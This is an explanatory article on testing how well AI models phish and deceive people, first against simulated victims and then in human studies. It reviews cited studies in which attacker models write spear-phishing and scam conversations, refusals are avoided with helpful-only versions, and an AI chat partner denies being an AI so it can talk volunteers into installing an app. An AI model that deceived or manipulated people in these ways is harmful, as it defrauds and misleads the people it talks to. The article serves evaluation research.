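# Testing AI social engineering in two stages: simulated targets first, human participants second

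## What is a tiered test, and why not simply test on people?

NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, roughly defines the term as deceiving people into giving up information, access or money, usually by gaining their trust first. NIST's *phishing* entry calls phishing "a digital form of social engineering". It is typically an email made to look as if it came from a bank or an employer, asking for, say, a password. The FBI received 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing in 2025, more than about any other online crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

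Language models can write such messages and converse with whoever replies, so researchers want to measure how well a given model deceives people, preferably before its release. The obvious method is to let the model try to deceive volunteers and count how many fall for it. A tiered test involves much less testing on people. Researchers first test every combination of model, message and simulated victim, and then test a chosen few on real people.

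The attacker model is the AI model whose ability to deceive or persuade is being tested. The lure is the message, call or conversation it uses to try to get the target to act. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a review of phishing text written by language models, breaks a typical lure into a pretext (an invented situation or identity), a requested action, cues that press the reader to comply, such as a deadline, and the link or other artifact that makes the action possible. A cell is one combination of attacker model, lure and target group, such as older people or office staff. Its compliance rate is the share of targets who take the requested action.

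### 480 cells

Testing every combination of twelve attacker models, ten lures and four target groups would mean 12 × 10 × 4 = 480 cells. With 200 participants per cell, that would take 96,000 people. Even then, if the true compliance rate in a cell were 10%, the test would measure it only to within about four percentage points either way.

Experiments of nearly that size exist. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. But they studied arguments about political issues, and it is much easier to ask volunteers to hear those than to be defrauded. A closer comparison is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people's beliefs and choices about public policy, finance and health.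 Testing that one model took nine studies and 10,101 participants. At the same rate, twelve models would need about 120,000 participants.

Akbulut and colleagues found that effects differed between subject areas and between the UK, the US and India. A model's score in one cell may therefore be a poor guide to its scores in neighboring cells, which is a reason to test the whole grid rather than a few cells.

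A phishing test also deceives its participants, so an ethics board has to approve it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk to a chatbot that in some conditions had a hidden agenda. A review board approved the study, which the researchers treated as authorized deception. They kept extreme and illegal harms out of the scenarios and told everyone about the hidden agenda at the end. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they measured small stand-ins for it. A board is unlikely to approve deceiving 96,000 people when many of the lures will probably fail.

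The tiered design therefore screens the cells before the human study. In the screen, the attacker model converses with a simulated target (a language model that plays the victim) in every cell. At fifty conversations per cell, this takes 24,000 conversations and no human participants. That is an ordinary size for such work. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) reports on 18,648 simulated conversations between attackers and victims. Each cell receives a score, and those that pass a cut-off go to the confirmation study, where human participants meet the selected lures. If ten cells pass, the confirmation study needs 2,000 participants, plus a control group to show what people do without the lure. Even with 200 controls, the total is a little over 2% of the original 96,000.

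(Fifty conversations may be too few, incidentally. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* the scam succeeded in only 4.1% to 5.4% of cases. If a cell's true success rate against the simulated target is 5%, fifty conversations will produce two or three successes on average, and about one such cell in thirteen will produce none. Simulated conversations are cheap, though, and a researcher can run more.)

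Other fields also test in stages. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, which concerns AI and biological weapons, compares automated tests of models to the laboratory studies that precede clinical trials of a drug. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a human study large enough to be informative costs millions.

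### What the simulation is for

Whether using simulated people is reasonable depends a good deal on how researchers use the results. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish three strategies and take the names of two from the sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans.

Under validate-then-simulate, researchers check the simulator against human results on some cases and, if the match looks good, trust it on others. In the running example, they might test twenty cells on people, find that the simulated results agree, and report simulated compliance rates for the other 460 as if they had come from people. Hullman and colleagues think this is unsuitable for confirming anything. The checked cases may have been in the simulator's training data, and it may make different kinds of errors on the other cases.

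Even the initial match can mean less than it seems to. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if it was statistically equivalent to the human effect within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 matched on 58 of 156 comparisons, but a baseline that always predicts "no effect" would also have matched on 42 of those 58, because the human effects there were small and precisely measured. The total of 58 therefore makes GPT-4 look better at predicting human effects than it was. Its predictions did reflect the experiments to some extent, since it matched on 16 comparisons where the baseline failed, and a simulator that ignored the experiments would have matched on only one or two such comparisons.

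Simulate-then-validate reverses the order. Researchers use the simulation to choose what to test on people, then draw their conclusions from the human results. A tiered design is one example of this strategy. Hullman and colleagues judge that such exploratory use "carries less risk, though efficiency gains are not guaranteed". The risk is lower because a human study follows, and its results will show whether the simulator overestimated the effect in a cell it sent forward. The gains are uncertain because a simulator's ranking is less precise than it looks. It might separate the top hundred cells from the bottom hundred quite well while the order within the top hundred is mostly noise, and a screen that sends ten cells forward depends on that order.

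Researchers can also use simulated participants to find unclear questions before recruiting people. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) have fifty simulated participants work through a draft questionnaire, then search their reasoning for signs that different people would understand a question differently. The answers need not be accurate, since a question with four incompatible readings is a bad question whoever came up with them. Researchers could use the same method to improve the questionnaire of a confirmation study. A screen requires more of its simulated targets, because its scores are useful only if cells that rank high with them also tend to rank high with people.

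The remaining strategy is statistical calibration, which uses human results on some cases to correct the simulated results on the rest. A tiered design can use this method because the confirmation study produces human results for cells that already have simulated ones. But ten cells chosen for their high scores are not a representative sample of the 480, so a correction learned from them may be wrong for the cells that scored low.

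### Targets, judges and forecasters

The statement "we used a language model to evaluate phishing" can mean at least three things. The model may have been a simulated target, which plays the victim, answers the attacker, and either gives in or doesn't. It may have been a transcript judge, which reads a finished message or conversation and rates it, for example for persuasiveness. Or it may have been an outcome forecaster, which reads a finished conversation and predicts what the human in it went on to do or believe.

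The names in the literature don't help. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta, had one model play the phishing victim while the attacker model tried to talk it into something like installing malware. An automated grader then scored the attempts, 250 for each attacker model. The paper refers to the victim as "a judge LLM", and it uses the same term for the grader. This matters when one reads the results. Wan and colleagues report a strong correlation (r = 0.89) between the judge's scores and those of four human evaluators, which sounds like evidence that the simulation is realistic. But the evaluators were grading transcripts. Nobody tried to phish them. The figure supports the transcript judge, at least on a small sample, and leaves open whether the simulated victim behaves like a person. (Wan and colleagues do say that it may not.)

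Simulated targets have the advantage of producing outcomes that researchers can count. *From Trust to Compromise* (Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues, 2026) presents PhishSim, a simulator in which an attack succeeds when the simulated victim completes a step outside the chat, such as submitting credentials on a malicious site. A confirmation study would record a similar outcome for a person.

Transcript judges measure persuasion less directly, because they can correctly label a message manipulative without showing whether it works. Shen and colleagues asked participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Only one score, a rating of overall persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Akbulut and colleagues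 similarly found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

Forecasters did better on Shen and colleagues' data. Four models, given the transcript and the person's initial rating, predicted the change in belief with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. This result alone doesn't justify using a forecaster in the screen, because those transcripts came from conversations with real people, which a screen doesn't have. This matters little for a single email, because the forecaster can work from the email and a description of the recipient. For a long conversation, it would have to read a simulated target's replies, and anything unrealistic in them would affect its forecast.

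*AgentPhishing* (2026) measures whether AI agents that handle email fall for phishing themselves. The test resembles a simulation of people, but the agent is the actual target. Its compliance is therefore a real failure, but isn't direct evidence of what a person would do with the same email.

### What the screen gives up

In the running example, 470 of the 480 cells are never tested on people. If the screen overrates a harmless cell, the confirmation study uses 200 participants and reveals the error. Underrating a dangerous cell, which is then called a missed cell, is much more serious because its lure is never tested on people and nothing in the results will show the mistake.

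Most behavioral research can tolerate a simulation that misses a real effect. Hullman and colleagues, who have psychology experiments and similar studies in mind, reasonably worry more about false positives, because a psychologist whose simulation overlooks a promising intervention has only lost an idea. A miss is more serious in a test of social engineering, because the overlooked condition may be the attack that works.

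A tiered test is therefore much better at showing danger than at showing safety. If people comply at high rates in the ten selected cells, the attacker models involved can deceive people, however crude the simulator that picked those cells. If hardly anyone complies, the result directly covers only those ten cells. What it implies about the other 470 depends on how well the simulator ranked them and how many cells were tested on people. If thirty cells were dangerous, even a perfect ranking would leave twenty of them untested.

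An attacking model can also score near zero in every cell because it refuses to write phishing messages, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. SecureBio accepts poor performance as evidence against a danger only when the testers have properly drawn out what the model can do. Wan and colleagues tested "helpful-only" versions of Meta's Llama 3 models so that safety training would not mask the models' ability.

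The grid covers only the conditions its designers chose, and its 24,000 conversations contain only ten lures. Hullman and colleagues repeat a warning about an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are searching the whole space of possibilities when they are searching only part of it.

Running more simulations with the same simulated target won't reveal the cells that target systematically underrates. To find them, researchers have to test a random sample of the rejected cells on people, called an audit sample. Auditing twenty cells would add 4,000 participants to the running example, tripling the human study to 6,000 people before controls. That is still a sixteenth of the number needed to test every cell.

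## How does the simulated first stage work?

Wan and colleagues built an early version of the screen in 2024, as one of Meta's tests of Llama 3, and most later simulators use the same basic parts. Their test measures spear phishing, which is phishing written for one particular person. They ran it on two Llama 3 models and three competitors (GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral 8x22B), in four steps:

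1. A language model writes a profile of an invented victim, including an occupation, interests, a location and a cultural background.
2. A language model plays that victim.
3. The attacker model chats with the victim, tries to build rapport, and then tries to get it to do something unsafe, such as installing malware or revealing details of its employer's security.
4. A grading model rates the finished conversation. Human graders rate a small sample as a check.

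The profile affects both sides of the conversation. The victim model plays the person the profile describes. In a sample conversation from Wan and colleagues, the attacker model, Llama 3 405B, also goes through the victim's personal attributes before choosing how to get the victim to open a malicious attachment. A more detailed profile therefore gives the attacker more information to use.

According to Meta's *Spear Phishing*, the documentation for the test's public code, the model chosen as judge also simulates the victim. Any quirk of that model can therefore affect the score twice. For example, a model that is easily swayed by flattery as the victim may also give flattering messages high scores as the judge.

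The human graders scored attackers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), with higher scores for building rapport and arguing convincingly and lower scores for repetition and weak arguments. Four people rated all five models on the same ten cases without knowing which model wrote each attack. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 1.53. The grading model scored every case and gave GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen significantly higher scores than Llama 3 405B and Mixtral. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 could help someone scale up moderately convincing phishing, but was unlikely to add much risk beyond models the public already had.

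A grade of 2.90 is hard to use in a two-stage design because it measures how well the attacker argued, while the confirmation study will measure how often people comply. Nobody knows what compliance rate a 2.90 corresponds to. Wan and colleagues also chart success rates for each goal, but automated scoring produced those too.

The comparison between models has another weakness. Wan and colleagues used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 but mention no such versions of its competitors, presumably because Meta had none. If GPT-4 Turbo sometimes refused to phish, those refusals lowered its score, a problem that hardly affected Llama.

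Simulation gave Wan and colleagues a fast, cheap test that they could repeat identically for every model. They acknowledge that the results are "more approximate than well-designed human participant studies", since a language model can only imitate a victim.

### What the victim has to do

Later simulators differ from earlier ones mostly in what counts as a success. The loosest standard requires only that the simulated victim agree. In a sample conversation from *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, the victim says it will set up an account and make a small test deposit. The researchers count this as a successful scam after seven turns, although the victim never makes the deposit, even in the simulation. A person could easily say the same thing to end a conversation politely.

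PhishSim closes this gap by counting an attack as successful only when the simulated victim completes a step outside the chat. A victim that chats for ten turns but never enters its password on the malicious site is not counted as compromised. Tewari and colleagues observe that existing simulators concentrate on requests for personal information inside the chat, which leaves out the end of a typical attack. They built the simulator partly to develop PhishGate, which estimates a conversation's risk while it is still going on, and they tested PhishGate with four language models. A first-stage screen could use their success rule without adopting the rest of their system.

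Conversely, an attack may do damage before the victim gives anything away. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents SE-VSim, a simulator of professional networking chats. The attacker poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tries to extract personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Each conversation lasts at most ten turns. An attack counts as highly successful if it obtains the information and partially successful if it only gains trust that the attacker could exploit later.

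SE-VSim bases its victims' personalities on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Kumarage and colleagues generated 100 malicious and 50 harmless conversations for each of the nine pairings of role and target information, or 1,350 in all. Two people and GPT-4o mini each labeled the success of the attacks in the 900 malicious conversations. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.796 (zero is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Nobody tried the attacks on human targets.

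Agreeable and conscientious simulated victims gave in most. Kumarage and colleagues take this as a sign of realism, because earlier research on people found similar patterns. The check is weak for conscientiousness, because the paper also cites research in which *low* conscientiousness makes people more vulnerable, so either result would have matched some earlier research.

Kumarage and colleagues generated the 450 harmless conversations mainly to test detectors, but these could also serve as a useful control because the attacker plays the same role without the malicious goal. If a simulated victim tells an honest recruiter as much as a dishonest one, its disclosures are weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

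Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, went further and simulated a whole office's email. They took the agents' roles and message histories from the Enron corpus, about 34,000 real emails among 149 people at the American energy company. Some agents then became attackers who controlled a colleague's account. An attack succeeded if the recipient clicked a link or opened an attachment, and failed if the recipient ignored or reported the email. Although the simulation used human data, no person received a phishing email.

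The results are given as AUC, a measure of how well the recipients told phishing from legitimate mail. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. When the attacker wrote to its most frequent contact without using any earlier emails, the AUC was 0.874. With ten earlier emails, it fell to 0.734. Workplace relationships mattered more. The AUC was 0.621 for emails between teammates, 0.563 from a manager to a direct report, and 0.463 from a manager two levels up, slightly worse than guessing. When a second compromised account sent supporting messages, the AUC for the most frequent contact fell from 0.734 to 0.604.

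An AUC is awkward for a screen, though, because it measures only how well a recipient distinguishes phishing from legitimate emails. A recipient who reports every email as phishing gets 0.5, the same as one who clicks on everything, even though the attacker fails with the first and succeeds with the second. A screen that copied this design should also record the click rate.

Grading the simulated conversations can favor a different attacker for the human stage than counting how often the target takes the requested action. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, the current public adaptation of Meta's test, reports both measures. In its April 2026 results, GPT-5.4 mini had the highest average grade for persuasion, rapport and argument (3.9 out of 5) but no successes in three conversations. GPT-5 mini had the lowest grade (1.9) but succeeded in one of its three. Three conversations per model are too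 few to show that persuasive models fail.

### Who plays the victim

The choice of victim model can matter as much as the choice of attacker. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, eight models each played both roles. In the English conversations, attackers' average success rates ranged from 0.4% for Qwen-Max to 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Grouped by victim, the average rates ranged from 0.8% against DeepSeek-R1 to 16.5% against Qwen-Max.

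If a screen runs fifty conversations per cell, about eight would succeed at Qwen-Max's average rate. At DeepSeek-R1's, about two cells in three would have no successes, leaving no way to rank those cells against each other. Since the screen exists to rank cells, a somewhat gullible victim may be more useful than one with a realistic average. An overly gullible victim would also make ranking difficult, because every cell would score near 100%. The simplest precaution is to run the grid with two or three victim models and check whether the same cells rank highest.

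Instructions to be wary also change the results. Miao and colleagues told their recipients to stay mindful of phishing, to represent the caution of real office workers. The victim in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* is an online shopper who wants to know what has happened to an order and has had no warning about fraud. A researcher can measure the effect of a warning by running the same lures with and without it. If the warning lowers the success rate in every cell by a similar proportion, the ranking stays the same. If it stops crude lures completely but hardly affects subtle ones, the ranking depends on whether the victim was warned.

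Even without a warning, a simulated target may catch every old lure. *AgentPhishing* tested six AI email agents on phishing emails from public collections, and all six caught every one. A simulated target built on a similar model could easily do the same. In that case, the first stage can't distinguish between attacker models unless they write new lures.

Simulated victims may also be too responsive. Miao and colleagues found that their agents sent too many messages, and suspect this is because models are trained to be helpful. They corrected the timing with a statistical model fitted to the real emails. That fixed how often the agents wrote, but simulated victims' willingness to do what an email asks would need a separate check against human results.

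The target groups in the running example, "older people" and "office staff", exist in the screen only as persona descriptions given to the victim model. Any difference between them reflects what that model has learned about such people, including stereotypes. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that their personality profiles leave out digital literacy, impulsiveness and the stress of the moment, any of which could matter more than agreeableness when an urgent message arrives.

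Some developers check their simulated victims against recordings of people. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes Bot Wars, a simulator of phone scams whose victims have demographic profiles. Its developers compared 3,200 simulated dialogues with 179 hours of human scam-baiting. But scam-baiters know they are talking to a scammer and play along to waste the scammer's time, so a close match with their conversations may show that the dialogue sounds natural, but not that the simulated victim gives in when a deceived person would.

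### How long and how often

The screen also has to set how long the encounter lasts. In *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025), the attacker sends one social media message containing a link, and the simulation ends when the victim decides whether to visit it. This suits a confirmation study that sends people a single message, but it would be a poor test of an attacker whose skill lies in answering a target's doubts.

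Simulated conversations need a turn limit, and the limit can affect whether an attack succeeds. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* allowed ten turns, and depending on the language, 30% to 41% of conversations ended with neither a successful scam nor a victim who had identified it. When Llama 3.1 405B was the attacker in English, the figure was 75%. Some of those attacks might have worked with more turns. Inspect Evals' default is five turns, which puts a slow attacker at a further disadvantage. If people in the confirmation study will talk to the attacker for twenty turns, the simulated victims should too.

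The fewer conversations a cell has, the more its score depends on chance. SE-VSim has ten conversations for each combination of role, information and kind of victim, so a different outcome in one conversation changes that combination's rate by ten percentage points. To measure how a group such as retirees responds, it is better to invent fifty retirees and have the attacker talk to each of them once, because fifty conversations with the same retiree only measure how that one character responds.

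### Refusals and breakdowns

The attacker model sometimes refuses to attack. Counting a refusal as a failed attempt makes a model with strong safety training look harmless, even though people can get around that training by rewording the request or, if the model's weights are public, by retraining it.

Suppose an attacker refuses in 45 of a cell's 50 conversations and succeeds in two of the other five. Its success rate is 4% of all conversations, which probably leaves the cell below the cut-off, but 40% of actual attempts, which would put it near the top. Neither figure is reliable enough to act on, because with five attempts the true success rate per attempt could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The researcher should collect more attempts, using a helpful-only version if the developer has one. If that isn't possible, the researcher should mark the cell as unmeasured and leave it out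 of the ranking.

*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* shows how much the bookkeeping can matter. It has a separate error category for conversations that collapse through refusal, repetition or incoherence. Among the English attackers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat DeepSeek-R1 by 14.5% to 12.2%. But 37.6% of DeepSeek-R1's conversations ended in error, against 4.5% of Claude's. If we leave the errors out, the order reverses, with DeepSeek-R1 at 19.6% and Claude at 15.2%. (This assumes that the collapsed conversations would otherwise have gone like the rest, which may not be true.)

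Most of those collapses probably weren't refusals by the attacker, since the researchers traced none of the attacker-side errors in English-language conversations to safety guardrails. A more common cause was the study's rule that attackers must write placeholders instead of real codes, links and amounts, which sometimes disrupted the conversation. A safety precaution in the test can therefore lower the models' scores.

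The victim model can refuse too. The researchers linked 73% of victim-side errors in English, and 87% in Chinese, to safety guardrails. A model that breaks character to say it can't take part in a scam looks a lot like one playing a victim who has seen through the scam, so a grader needs explicit instructions for telling them apart. Grading can also produce false zeros. Until April 2026, the Inspect Evals code could silently record a zero when it failed to read a judge model's unexpectedly formatted scores. It now handles the usual formatting and logs a warning when it can't read a score.

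Some refusals affect the screen before it starts, because researchers design around them. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* used social media messages partly because models often refuse to impersonate institutions such as banks. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* used only models that could keep up the role-play without constant safety interruptions. Both choices are practical for studying how scams unfold, but in a screen they would exclude some of the most obvious lures or some of the attacker models. The results would not reveal the omission, because untested lures and models get no score.

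### What 480 cells would cost

Providers charge for language models by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than an average English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A mid-priced model is enough for the victim and the judge. Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and OpenAI kept those prices for GPT-6.2 Sol.

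The estimate below assumes ten messages from each side, 200 tokens per message, 1,000 tokens of instructions for each model, and 300 tokens of hidden reasoning per turn, which count as output. Each model rereads its instructions and the whole conversation before every reply. Over ten turns, the attacker reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and 18,000 tokens of conversation, which grows by 400 tokens per exchange (400 × 45), for a total of 28,000 input tokens. The victim reads one more message per turn than the attacker, so its total is 30,000.

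| Role | Input tokens | Output tokens | Dollars per million tokens (input, output) | Dollars per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | 28,000 | 5,000 | 8, 40 | 0.224 + 0.200 = 0.424 |
| Simulated target | 30,000 | 5,000 | 2, 10 | 0.060 + 0.050 = 0.110 |
| Transcript judge | 5,000 | 500 | 2, 10 | 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015 |
| Total | 63,000 | 10,500 | | 0.549 |

The estimated cost of the screen's 24,000 conversations is 24,000 × $0.549, or about $13,200. This is probably too high, because it is based on the top price for all twelve attackers and excludes discounts for rereading the same text. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for such rereading, which would remove most of the attacker's input cost.

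Changing the victim and judge models makes a moderate difference to the total cost. With top-priced models in all three roles, the total is about $22,200. The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models* lists GPT-6 Luna's price as $0.10 and $0.50, and using it for both roles brings the total down to about $10,300. That saves less than $3,000, so it makes sense to choose the victim model for its behavior rather than its price.

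Single emails are much cheaper than conversations. On the same assumptions, writing an email costs about 2.8 cents and having a simulated target read it and decide costs about 0.7 cents, so the whole grid costs around $850. Anthropic's rate card also lists a 50% discount for work submitted in batches, which suits emails better than conversations because each turn in a conversation must wait for the previous one.

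Cost rises in proportion to the number of repeats. Running 500 conversations per cell instead of 50 would reduce the margin of error for a true success rate of 5% from about six percentage points to about two, but would raise the total cost to roughly $132,000. Budgets limit such tests in practice. For example, Inspect Evals ran only three of its hundred phishing cases per model to control costs.

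The larger expense may be the time people spend checking outcomes. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, the attacker model labeled the outcome of each conversation and two trained annotators checked the labels. One person checking all 24,000 conversations in the running example at three minutes each would need 1,200 hours. Kumarage and colleagues found labeling just 900 conversations by hand extremely laborious, so they tried GPT-4o mini as an annotator. A screen that counts an action outside the conversation, as PhishSim does, avoids much of this work because software can record whether the victim entered the password. People would still need to read a sample to catch refusals and conversations that broke down.

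## What can a human study measure, and what do ethics boards allow?

The cells that pass the screen go on to the confirmation study, which should show how often people comply. Researchers measure compliance in different ways. They may ask participants to rate a phishing email or to say what they would do after a scam call, count clicks on a link sent to participants' own inboxes, or have a new online friend recommend an app and see who installs it. The closer a study comes to a real attack, the more the researchers have to hide from participants, and the more safeguards an ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) will want.

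### Rating emails known to be fake

The least deceptive method is to show people phishing emails and tell them the emails are phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 working adults in the US. Participants gave their employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project they worked on with that coworker. GPT-4o used these details to write eight emails per person, two at each of four levels of personalization. The lowest level used only the employer's name, and the highest added the coworker and the project. Participants rated how convincing each email was, from 0 to 100, and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

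Average convincingness rose from 56.6 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest, and the share of participants who chose to open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Personal details can also backfire. One participant, whose email asked them to bring lesson plans, commented that they don't do lesson plans.

The researchers chose a survey because a field test would have meant sending deceptive emails about real coworkers into workplaces. The ethics board classed the study as minimal risk. The consent form explained that the emails were fictional and AI-generated, and participants saw them only within the survey. The researchers deceived nobody, so no debriefing was necessary. They excluded minors and other vulnerable groups.

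This kind of study is good for comparing versions of a lure, but it doesn't measure how often people would actually comply. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of the emails, but they knew every email was phishing and were guessing what they would do if they didn't. The survey also included no legitimate emails, so it can't show whether people would tell them apart from phishing.

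*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a slightly more realistic test. Its 70 participants rated how suspicious malicious and harmless emails seemed. Some participants saw real spear-phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than the harmless ones. Those who saw AI-written spear phishing rated it 0.36 points less suspicious than the harmless emails. This comparison required only a small omission, as the researchers didn't mention that the study was about AI-generated phishing. At the end, participants who had misjudged a malicious email received automated feedback on the warning signs.

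### Saying what one would do about a scam call

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Verdun and colleagues gave each of 4,100 US adults one recording or transcript of a call. The 37 versions covered five scam stories, six AI voice systems and human callers for comparison. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36.1%, for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress, according to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*.

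Both figures include people who answered "unsure". A confirmation study should report "yes" and "unsure" separately, because readers will otherwise take 36.1% as the share who would comply. Counting the "unsure" answers is still defensible, since a persistent caller might well win some of those people over. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 110 people, so the true rate for the sister call could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 45%. The cloned voice was presumably not that of the participant's own sister, and a familiar voice might work better.

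Asking people to judge a call also seems to make them suspicious. Participants recognized human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the scenario. Few people answering an ordinary phone call would so readily think they were talking to a machine.

A study like this needs little or no deception. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean project on scam detection, gives an idea of what a board expects. The researchers first sent participants an information sheet covering the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits, and obtained written consent. Participants then spent 30 to 40 minutes watching a video of a simulated scam call and answering questions about each stage. Korea's central institutional review board approved the study. Asking at each stage shows where in the scam people begin to have doubts.

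### Clicking a real link

To find out what people actually do, researchers have to send the lure to someone who isn't expecting it. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They didn't mention phishing or click tracking. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person, then wrote and sent an email based on what it found.

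The fully automated emails had a click rate of 54%. Emails by human experts also reached 54%, AI emails with some human editing reached 56%, and an ordinary phishing email, the control, reached 12%. A university board reviewed the study beforehand. Afterwards the researchers explained everything to the participants and advised them on how to protect themselves. (The journal version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, gives the same rates.)

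The gap between 54% and 12% is convincing even with about 25 people per group. The tie between AI and human experts is much less convincing, because a study with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 35 percentage points. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

The cover story may have raised all the rates, because someone who has agreed to receive targeted emails is more likely to open one and click. However, only 60 of the 101 participants were active, meaning they claimed their gift card within a week or clicked. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some participants never checked their email. If so, the rate among those who did would be higher, but dividing the clicks by 60 would overstate it because clicking was one way to count as active.

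Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a far larger test on about 7,700 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. Language models running on the researchers' own machines wrote personalized emails from public information about each recipient. The click rate was 10.0%, against 3.7% for a generic AI-written email and 4.1% for a generic human-written one. (The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, while the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. On the latter basis, it would be 10.4%.)

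That is almost triple the generic rate, but some of the difference comes from who received which email. Personalized emails could only go to people with information online, while most generic ones went to people without any. As a check, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six subgroups and averaged just under 6%. Measured against this fairer baseline, personalization still had a substantial effect, raising the click rate about 1.7 times.

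In Czybik and colleagues' study, a phishing researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets got a click rate of 24.2%, much higher than the AI's. This result differs from the 54% tie that Heiding and colleagues found, but the two studies compared different things. Czybik and colleagues compared small local models with a person who wrote each email individually, while Heiding and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a single human-written email. Neither comparison shows how a current frontier model would do against a skilled human who writes carefully for each target.

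Czybik and colleagues did not get ethics board approval because neither their institute nor the university where they ran the study has a board, which they describe as common in Europe. They also did not obtain informed consent. They made the study part of the university's phishing training, which employees could not opt out of. The administration, the data protection officers and the elected staff council approved the study. A week before the first phishing email, employees received training material and a warning that an exercise was coming. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise, and everyone received an explanation at the end. The researchers read every email before sending it, removed four, and analyzed clicks without identifying anyone.

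They justify the lack of consent under the Menlo Report, a US guide to the ethics of computer research. They argue that the employees would have received test phishing emails anyway, so the personalized ones added little risk. That is reasonable for an employer that already runs such exercises, but it would not justify an AI company phishing the public. The advance warning probably also lowered the click rate. The university's spam filter was set to let the emails through, so the test measured how people respond to phishing that reaches them.

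A click is also only the beginning of most attacks. Someone who clicks may still close the page when it asks for a password.

### A week of conversation

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues imitated the friendship over seven days in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that sent short messages with typos and pauses, and denied being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

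Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app the AI suggested and about four (18%) installed the one the human suggested. Since everyone had both partners, the right test uses only the people who installed one app and not the other. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if nobody installed the human's app alone. If one person did, the p-value rises to 0.07. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so the apps themselves may also have affected the result. There is stronger evidence that participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007).

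The study relied on more deception than the others, and the ethics board approved it on four grounds:

- The risks were no greater than in everyday online messaging, where people can't be sure who they are talking to.
- Telling participants about the AI in advance would have defeated the purpose.
- No method without deception could have answered the question.
- Participants would learn the truth immediately afterwards and could have their data deleted.

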